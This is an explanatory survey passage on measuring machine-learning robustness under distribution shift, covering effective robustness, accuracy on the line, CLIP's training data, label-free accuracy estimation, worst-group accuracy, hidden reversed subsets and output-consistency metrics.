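Robustness to artificial changes mostly did not carry over to natural shifts. Among models that were not part of the baseline, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness on adversarial attacks. One ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted images had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions but −0.1 on ImageNetV2. It gained 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, so training on distortions helped with some natural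 shifts. Corruption scores also correlated better with results on still frames from videos, at 0.61 and 0.52 on two datasets.

Results from adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, show why τ is necessary. Taori and colleagues tested models on sets of nearly identical video frames and counted a model as right only if it classified every frame in a set correctly. On one dataset, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. On another, the figures were +3.9 and −0.7. These models lost less accuracy than others when the frame changed, but they started from a lower accuracy, and on the first dataset an ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate even on the hardest frames. Adversarial training can improve both measures, however. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model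 had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7.

Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and its gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 points higher than expected, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images scored up to about 1.5 points higher. The most accurate model, which used 300 million images from Google, scored 1.1 points higher, with a drop of 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. But another model trained on the same 300 million images scored 0.2 points lower than expected. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.4 points, and differences of a few tenths mean little.

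The amount of training data alone does not explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of the full set, accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift.

### Accuracy on the line

A pattern found on ImageNet might not hold for other datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on a wider range of tasks, including classifying satellite photographs and wildlife pictures and estimating the poses of objects. For each shift, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The points often fell close to a straight line, a pattern they called *accuracy on the line*.

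| Source → target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) → CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same kind of image with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 → images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects → new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |

On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images, fell on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy as modern neural networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line, but it stayed on the line. This suggests that a new architecture alone may not make a model more robust than its ID accuracy predicts. It also makes choosing a model easier, because where the line holds, the model with the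 best ID accuracy will usually have the best OOD accuracy too. The line does not hold for every shift, and tissue slides from a new hospital are one exception.

Miller and colleagues also showed how such a line can arise in a simple case. Let there be two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let each input be x = yμ plus random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier adds up the features of x with weights θ, which we can scale to length 1, and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

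acc_P = Φ(θ·μ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift change the mean μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise σ to cσ. Putting the new values into the formula and applying the inverse of Φ gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (b/cσ) · θ·Δ

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so θ·Δ is close to zero, typically around 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions. Linear classifiers then lie close to one line with slope a/c, whatever their weights. If a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy will have about 81.5% OOD accuracy. Plots on the Φ⁻¹ scale, called the *probit*, look almost the same as plots on the logit scale.

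The argument assumes that the weights are independent of the direction of the shift. This assumption is reasonable if the training data came only from the source distribution. If the data also included examples from elsewhere, those examples may carry information about Δ, and the model can end up above the line. This happened only sometimes in the experiments. Models trained first on ImageNet and then on satellite images stayed on the satellite line, but models trained the same way on wildlife pictures followed a different line.

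### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, rose further above the ImageNet line than any other model in these years. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with their captions to match each image to its own caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a duck", and picks the best match. It can do this *zero-shot*, without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, and that the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data shrank by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP's accuracy dropped by about six points instead of the usual 12.

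CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts at test time and the *contrastive loss*, the training objective that rewards correct matches. Earlier experiments with random subsets had ruled out the number of images.

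To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained CLIP-style models on these images and texts, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The caption-trained models reached only about 32% accuracy on ImageNet, so captions might still help at a larger scale. Starting from the text component of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which partly addresses this concern.

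They also ran the reverse test, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They first trained a model on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They then taught it the ImageNet classes using the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one class name. This model had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted data. A CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions had 37.9% and 19.9%, and similar effective robustness. Training with contrastive losses on ImageNet images brought little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied training images. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use such images without labelling them by hand.

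In over a hundred experiments with prompts, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, which exposed a weakness in the score. Fang and colleagues got the same effect by mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. The invented line shows why. A model with 90% ID accuracy and 81.4% accuracy under shift has an effective robustness of zero. If it guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half of all images, its accuracies fall to about 45% and 41%. The line predicts 34% under shift for a model with 45% ID accuracy, so the guessing model's effective robustness is +7 points, the same as model A's.

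Something similar may explain an odd pair of results from Taori and colleagues. A ResNet-50 trained on blurred photographs classified only 32% of ImageNet images correctly, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was +1.3, slightly higher than that of the most accurate model in the study, which classified 88% correctly.

### More than one source

If the training images explain CLIP's robustness, it is unclear why ImageNet accuracy should count as its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, since OpenAI did not train CLIP on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that evaluating models on a single ID test set is misleading when their training data differ.

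When ImageNet models were compared with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set, the result depended on how ID accuracy was measured. The YFCC models looked more robust when it was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on held-out YFCC images. A model tends to do worse on a test set that does not match its training data, so the line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy then gives a low prediction, which the model can easily exceed.

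Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training set:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

This replaces the line with a plane. Effective robustness is still actual OOD accuracy minus predicted accuracy. For example, let w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.4 and b = −0.3. An ImageNet model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC is predicted to reach 49% on the target. A YFCC model with 50% and 60% is predicted to reach 47%. If both match their predictions, both have zero effective robustness. Yet the first model's accuracy drops 21 points from ImageNet to the target, while the second's drops only three. From YFCC to the target, the first gains nine points and the second loses 13.

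To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They then did the same with LAION, another collection of captioned web images. The table shows effective robustness, in points, averaged over four targets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

| Comparison | Models trained on | Using ImageNet accuracy only | Using both ID accuracies |
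|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

CLIP's advantage almost disappears. Some of this was bound to happen, because a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting. But for LAION and ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98, far more than an irrelevant predictor would add. Shi and colleagues also tested models that were not used in the fit. For CLIP models that another group had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. The results varied by test set, with these models still scoring +7.5 on ImageNet-R but slightly below zero on sketches and ObjectNet.

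The method requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out OpenAI's original CLIP and most commercial models. It also assumes that no model was trained on images like those in the target data, but web collections probably contain sketches and paintings, just as they contain blurred photographs. Taori and colleagues had the same worry about the models trained on Instagram pictures.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) accepts that the advantage vanishes when YFCC is the source, but maintains that most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust to shifts *from ImageNet*. The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. If CLIP and another model have equal ImageNet accuracy, someone who expects to classify sketches should probably choose CLIP. But there is little evidence that CLIP's training method produces robustness beyond what its data would give any model.

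### Estimating accuracy without labels

Computing any of these scores requires labels for the target data, which a hospital with a new scanner may not have. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate OOD accuracy without them. They used the *agreement* of two models, which is the share of inputs for which both give the same output. When models' source and target accuracies fell on a line, the source and target agreements of pairs of neural networks also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement did not follow a line when accuracy didn't.

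In the simplest version of the method, the evaluator measures how often many pairs of models agree on each dataset, fits a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale, and uses the line to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 76% ID accuracy, it gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 66%, compared with 64% from the true accuracy line, which has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309.

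The method's estimates are typically off by about two points. A refined version, which also uses each model's own agreements with the others, had an average error of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on satellite images. On tissue slides and wildlife pictures, where the lines fitted badly, the errors were 5.5 and 5.0. An evaluator can check the fit without labels, and so can tell when the estimates are likely to be less reliable. An evaluator with only one model can save copies of it during training and compare those, though the estimates are less accurate. The method works only for neural networks. For other kinds of model, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line, and Baek and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

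Some shifts cannot be detected by any such method. If a second hospital takes identical X-rays but diagnoses pneumonia by a stricter standard, every model gives the same outputs as before, so agreement between models stays the same while their accuracy changes.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) compared ten methods for predicting OOD performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. Some methods use agreement, some use the model's confidence, and others check whether its output stays the same when the image is slightly altered. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method puts the models in the right order, and a negative correlation means it tends to reverse the order. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above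 0.7.

| Target data | Effective methods (of 10) | Correlation for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions | 9 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Wildlife pictures from new camera sites | 0 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 2 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays from one patient subgroup | 1 | −0.53 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most. They did worst on three datasets that each consist of a subgroup on which models usually perform badly. Yu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations make models confidently wrong on these subgroups. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may be sure that a blond man is not blond. When Yu and colleagues split a dataset by class, without such a correlation, the methods worked about as well as usual.

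A hospital would have particular reason to be careful, because Baek and colleagues' method had the smallest average error of the methods they compared on the tissue slides, but tended to rank worse models higher in the later test, which used different models. The correlation measures only whether the models are ranked in the right order, so even a value of 1 does not show that the predicted accuracies are right.

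### What a score of zero means

Effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. If other models had produced the line logit(acc_Q) = logit(acc_P) − 0.2, model A's expected OOD accuracy would be 76.6% instead of 67.9%. Its effective robustness would then be −2 points instead of +7, even though the model itself would be the same. The same effect appears in Shi and colleagues' LAION comparison. The ImageNet models there averaged −5.05 points when expected accuracy was calculated from ImageNet accuracy alone, because the baseline included LAION models. If the baseline had included only ImageNet models, as in Taori and colleagues' study, the ImageNet models' average would have been close to zero.

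A score of zero therefore means a model is typical of the baseline, and the baseline models may all handle the shift badly. A typical ImageNet model loses 12 points on ImageNetV2, where people lose almost nothing, and still scores about zero. If every pneumonia model in a baseline relied on the hooks at the edges of X-rays, the line would include the resulting loss at other hospitals, and a new model with the same fault would also score zero.

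## What does an average over changed data conceal?

Each score so far pools all the target data. Suppose a pneumonia model is right on 95% of X-rays for nine tenths of the patients at a new hospital, but on only 40% for the remaining tenth, whose images contain misleading cues. Its OOD accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. A second model is right on 88% of images in both groups, for an OOD accuracy of 88%. The first model has the higher average, even though its accuracy for a tenth of the patients is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

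*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. If group g makes up a share w_g of the data and the model's accuracy on it is acc_g, then

average accuracy = Σ w_g · acc_g
worst-group accuracy = min acc_g

The first model's worst-group accuracy is 40% and the second's is 88%. The groups' shares don't appear in the second formula, so worst-group accuracy stays the same when the mix of patients changes. The average does change, and the second model's is higher once the group with misleading hooks exceeds about 13% of patients. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, worst-group accuracy is the lowest average that any mix of the groups can produce.

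Worst-group accuracy reflects only one group's results and depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Chance variation in the test sample also tends to lower it. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups, and the evaluator tests 100 images per group, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 85% on average. Dividing the same images into smaller groups makes this worse, and if every image were its own group, a single mistake would bring the score to zero.

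Whether average or worst-group accuracy is the appropriate score depends on which failure matters. WILDS, a collection of benchmark datasets that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, contains examples of both cases. In its Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Average accuracy estimates how well the model would perform at that hospital. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and the comments mention eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. Worst-group accuracy is more informative here because a moderation system that fails on comments about one religion is a problem even if it works on average. If 10% of comments about every identity were toxic, a model that never flagged anything would have an average accuracy of 90%. Its worst-group accuracy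 would be zero if toxic and harmless comments about each identity were counted as separate groups.

### Why a better model can do worse elsewhere

Relying on a spurious correlation should raise a model's accuracy at its home hospital and lower it elsewhere. Suppose a model receives two numbers for each X-ray, one from the lungs and one from the hooks. These average 1 and 0.5 for patients with pneumonia, and −1 and −0.5 for healthy patients. Both have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and half the patients have pneumonia. The model multiplies the hook number by a weight, adds it to the lung number, and diagnoses pneumonia if the sum is positive. The table gives its accuracy at the home hospital and at three others.

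| Weight on hooks | Home | Hooks half as informative | Hooks uninformative | Hooks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 86.2% | 84.9% | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 74.9% |

A weight of 0.5 works best on ID data, so ordinary training would move towards it. But each gain on ID data brings a larger loss on data where the hooks are reversed, so these models would fall on a downward slope in a plot of OOD against ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues derived an upward line by assuming that a model's weights are unrelated to the direction of the shift. That assumption fails here because training rewards reliance on the hooks, which are the feature that the shift changes.

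*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulated regression. A model that used every feature did better than one that used only the causal feature when the other features kept their relation to the answer, but did worse when that relation reversed. The study also found hardly any such change in the real datasets that Nastl and Hardt examined in 2024, so those datasets gave little reason to prefer causal features.

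The downward slope appears only if the models differ mainly in how much they use the hooks. Suppose a newer model reads lungs better, so that its lung number averages 1.5 instead of 1, and it gives the hooks the weight that is best at home. It scores 94.3% at home and 89.7% where the hooks are reversed, higher than every model in the table at both hospitals. If it gave the hooks no weight, it would score 93.3% at both. Models that differ mainly in how well they read lungs will show an upward trend, even though using the hooks lowers the best model's score by several points where the hooks are reversed.

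### Inverse patterns in real data

By 2022 researchers had compared many models on many datasets and had almost never found that models with better in-distribution performance did worse out of distribution. A common explanation was that real shifts are mild. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argued that the choice of models was also a cause.

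They started with Camelyon17 and ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalises copies for being sensitive to the same features. This added 24,000 models that relied on a wider variety of features.

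Among the ordinary models, more passes through the data tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. The effect was small, and in some cases visible only on an enlarged plot, but it appeared for nearly all ten networks. It was obvious among the more varied models, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell, so the models with the highest ID accuracy were not the best at the new hospital.

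Teney and colleagues also made the pattern disappear by keeping only the ordinary models with ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely differing OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset in 2022. Differences between the networks had hidden the trend within each one. Earlier studies had relied on different architectures for variety, but these often learn similar features.

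Teney and colleagues also tested five more datasets, using only standard training methods, and found inverse patterns in four. This partly answers the objection that nobody would deploy most of the 24,000 varied models. In one of the four datasets, models sorted the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, and the test abstracts came from a different period. Higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy both within and between training methods. Another was Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of birds pasted onto two types of background, where the link between bird and background reverses in the test data. Models are usually scored on it by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. An inverse pattern is unsurprising in Waterbirds because its designers built in the reversal. The abstracts are therefore better evidence that inverse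 patterns occur without anyone arranging them.

Developers often save several versions of a model during training and keep the one with the highest ID accuracy. On these datasets, they would be discarding the versions that do best on changed data.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal the fault

If models that use spurious correlations do well on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show that a model avoids them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call such a benchmark *misspecified*. (Teney and colleagues use the same word for a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy.)

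*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a research summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tubes will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing it at a second hospital will not reveal this failure if most X-rays of collapsed lungs there also show tubes.

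The benchmark therefore has to change the spurious correlation enough that a model relying on it scores worse than one that ignores it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) states, in an earlier version of the argument, that the correlation must reverse in the target data or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the table of hook weights, the model that relies most on hooks scores 84.3% at the hospital where they are half as informative, slightly better than the 84.1% of the model that ignores them. The hooks have to lose just over half their strength before the ranking of these two models changes.

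The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. This gives evaluators a simple check, because a strong upward line means the benchmark does not meet the conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues applied the check to image datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, another widely used collection, and found that most still showed the line. In one DomainBed dataset, PACS, models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches, which are new in style but not designed to mislead. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already made a similar distinction, describing PACS and another DomainBed dataset, VLCS, as dominated by "diversity shift", meaning new kinds of input. It contrasts them with Colored MNIST, in which researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green to create a spurious correlation.

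Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers favour benchmarks in which accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data are not strongly positively correlated. They also recommend against averaging results over several datasets, since the average can hide the few that are informative, and suggest looking for events that change correlations naturally, such as a pandemic.

This advice suits someone who wants to know whether a training method removes reliance on spurious correlations. A hospital that only has to choose a model and expects PACS-like changes can still use a benchmark with a strong upward line. The check also works in only one direction, since a missing line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for spurious correlations. Wrong labels, among other things, can also break the line.

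### Searching for the hidden subset

A benchmark might contain misleading cases, but too few to affect the average. The table extends the example from the start of the section to two weaker models.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on nine tenths | OOD accuracy on one tenth | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 60% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 50% | 81.5% |
| 97% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |

The averages rise with ID accuracy, while accuracy on the last tenth of patients falls. An evaluator who knew which patients belonged to that tenth could measure their accuracy separately, but usually no label identifies them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets from the models' errors alone.

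They first train a large number of models on the source data, between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset, with more than 35 architectures and a range of training settings. They measure each model's ID accuracy and record whether it classified each target example correctly. Then they fix a subset size S and give each target example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1. A computer adjusts the weights to minimise

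corr(acc_ID, acc_s) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

Here acc_s is a model's accuracy on the weighted examples. The correlation is computed across models, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ determines how strictly. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, so they select a subset of the examples. If the correlation is negative, models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse on that subset.

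Salaudeen and colleagues repeated this for many subset sizes and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The results below come from their preprint.

| Target data | Examples | Correlation on all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 |
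| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 |
| Wildlife pictures, new camera site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 |

The X-ray models learned from four public collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth collection from a single institution. Across all the images in that collection, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher OOD accuracy. On a subset of 55,000 images, they tended to have lower OOD accuracy, though the preprint gives two values for the correlation, −0.46 and −0.60. The negative correlation was much stronger on smaller subsets, at −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance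 did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or conditions of the lining around the lungs.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The 75 percent figure should be read with caution. A correlation of −0.46 means that models with better average performance tended to do worse on the subset, with many exceptions, but it doesn't measure how much worse.

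The size of a subset can also mislead. Suppose every model gets 60 out of 100 images right, while better models do worse on another 10 and better on the last 30. A search could select the 60 and the 10 together, and the correlation on these 70 images would be negative. The ranking would reverse on 70% of the data, but only 10 images would cause the reversal. The size of the excluded subset matters too, because a better model that loses one point on 77% of the X-rays has to gain more than three points on the other 23% to come out ahead overall.

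### Would a search always find something?

Given any fixed set of models and tens of thousands of images, a computer could probably find a subset of the images that reverses the models' ranking. Even if every model guessed at random, the weaker ones would by luck be right on some images that the stronger ones got wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the models. They chose the subset using 60% of the models, chose the search settings using another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. Lucky guesses by the first group would not recur in the last group, so the reversal must reflect something that the models share. Models of similar design might share accidental quirks, so the researchers also chose subsets using some architecture families and tested those subsets on others. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held.

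Other comparisons support the result. Random subsets of the same size kept a positive correlation, 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays. The search also failed to find large reversed subsets in some data, though it should have found them if searching always produced them. On the sketches, it could reverse the ranking on only 6% of the images, which may be too few to be informative.

When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that the most models got wrong, the correlation was usually close to zero, so they concluded that OODSelect does not merely find difficult or mislabelled examples. For the X-rays, however, the correlation was −0.40 on the 5,000 hardest images. Mislabelled images could contribute to a negative correlation, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. New models would show the same pattern, so dividing the models does not rule out this explanation.

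An experiment with vision-language models, which classified the images without training on the source data, is some evidence that wrong labels do not explain the reversal. The models' accuracy on the source data and on the selected subsets rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. If wrong labels dominated the subsets, the vision-language models that were more accurate on the source data should have been less accurate on the subsets. The result fits the view that the reversal comes from something models learn from the source data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, because both sets of images may be unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

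The held-out checks used new models but the same images, so they show that the subset is a stable feature of this dataset, but not whether next year's patients at the same hospital would include a similar group. A hospital could act on the finding only if it could recognise the group in advance. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, among other things, but these differences do not provide a rule for identifying its members. For the natural images, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the subsets apart, but the descriptions, such as "frost" and "motion blur", were inconsistent.

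Researchers also disagree about whether to call these correlations spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues associate Wenzel and colleagues with the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on the target data as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation can help on average because the training and test data share the same historical bias, and still harm the people it doesn't fit. In the preprint, they say that the upward line is "often" an artefact of averaging over different kinds of example, but in the published abstract they make the more cautious claim that it can be.

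### Shortcuts in question answering

Text models can also rely on spurious correlations, which NLP researchers often call *shortcuts*. A model asked to find an answer in a passage might instead pick a name from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that accuracy on a new question-answering dataset will reveal such failures. It compares the results of out-of-distribution tests with specific failures already documented in these models.

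Testing a model on new data can fail to reveal its reliance on a shortcut that also works on that data. Suppose the word-matching shortcut gives the right answer to 90% of the questions in both the source and the target dataset. A model that is right on 95% of those questions and 40% of the others scores 89.5% on both datasets. Because its accuracy doesn't drop, an evaluator who saw only the two averages could call it perfectly robust. Only an evaluator who had already thought of the shortcut could separate the questions where it works from those where it fails, which would reveal a gap of 55 points even within the source data.

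Evidence from related tasks suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of test data. Teney and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task whose training data are known for shortcuts. On three test sets with severe shifts, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions. In their own question-answering experiments, which used milder shifts, the two accuracies rose together. McCoy and colleagues found that copies of one language model that differed only in their random seeds scored about the same on ordinary test data but varied widely on the HANS test set.

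## How consistent are the model's outputs?

*Output consistency* is the share of cases in which a model gives the same output for inputs that deserve the same answer. For example, a hospital can brighten an X-ray slightly, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs. Measuring this kind of robustness doesn't require labels, because the hospital only needs to know that the correct diagnosis is the same for both versions. Consistency measures compare one model's outputs on several versions of an input, whereas the agreement methods described earlier compare two models on the same input.

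### Counting changed outputs

Along with ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The *flip probability* is how often the model's output differs from its output on the previous frame. For m sequences of n frames, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the formula as

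FP = 1 / (m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

Here xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, and the inner sum starts at the second frame. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match. A model's *flip rate* is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, so it depends on the reference model, just as the corruption error does.

Consistency can be measured by comparing a model's output on each image with its output on either the previous image or the original, and the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a technician brightens an X-ray in four steps. Across the five images, model E outputs pneumonia, pneumonia, none, none, none, and model F outputs pneumonia, none, pneumonia, pneumonia, pneumonia. E changes its output in one of the four steps (25%) and F in two (50%), so F is less consistent by the first measure. E is less consistent by the second, because its output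 differs from the original on 75% of the brightened images, compared with 25% for F. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare with the original when the change is random noise, because noisy frames have no natural order. That comparison also suits a hospital that takes one picture of each patient. Comparing neighbouring frames makes more sense for video, where a flickering output is itself a problem.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, use a stricter count for language models:

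OutputConsistency = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the output is the same for every version of input i]

A case counts as inconsistent if even one version produces an unusual answer, so the score depends heavily on how many versions the evaluator tries. If each version independently has a 2% chance of producing an unusual answer, consistency is about 96% with two versions and 62% with 24. Figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same number and kind of versions.

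### Comparing probabilities

If the probability a model assigns to pneumonia falls from 90% to 60% when a doctor rewords the notes, the output is still "pneumonia", so the counts above miss the change. Yet they count a fall from 51% to 49% as a full change because the output changes. Comparing the probabilities avoids both problems.

For models that generate text, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proposes the metric

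R_stab(f) = E_x [ 1 − max D_T(x, x′) / C_max ]
D_T(x, x′) = (1/T) Σₜ D(pₜ(· | x), pₜ(· | x′))

The maximum is over all inputs x′ within a set distance of x, and E_x is the average over inputs. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and pₜ is its probability distribution for token t. To calculate D_T, the evaluator fixes a reference answer of T tokens, usually the one the model gives to x when it always picks the most probable token. At each step, the model receives the same beginning of this answer after both x and x′, and D measures how much its two next-token distributions differ. Without a shared beginning, one different word early on could make the two answers diverge, and the later steps would no longer be comparable.

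For D, Maloyan uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = ½(p + q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, so C_max is 1. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives pneumonia a probability of 90% for the original notes, 60% for one rewording and 45% for another. The divergences from the original are 0.09 and 0.18. If these are the only rewordings allowed, the score uses the larger divergence, so this patient's score is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

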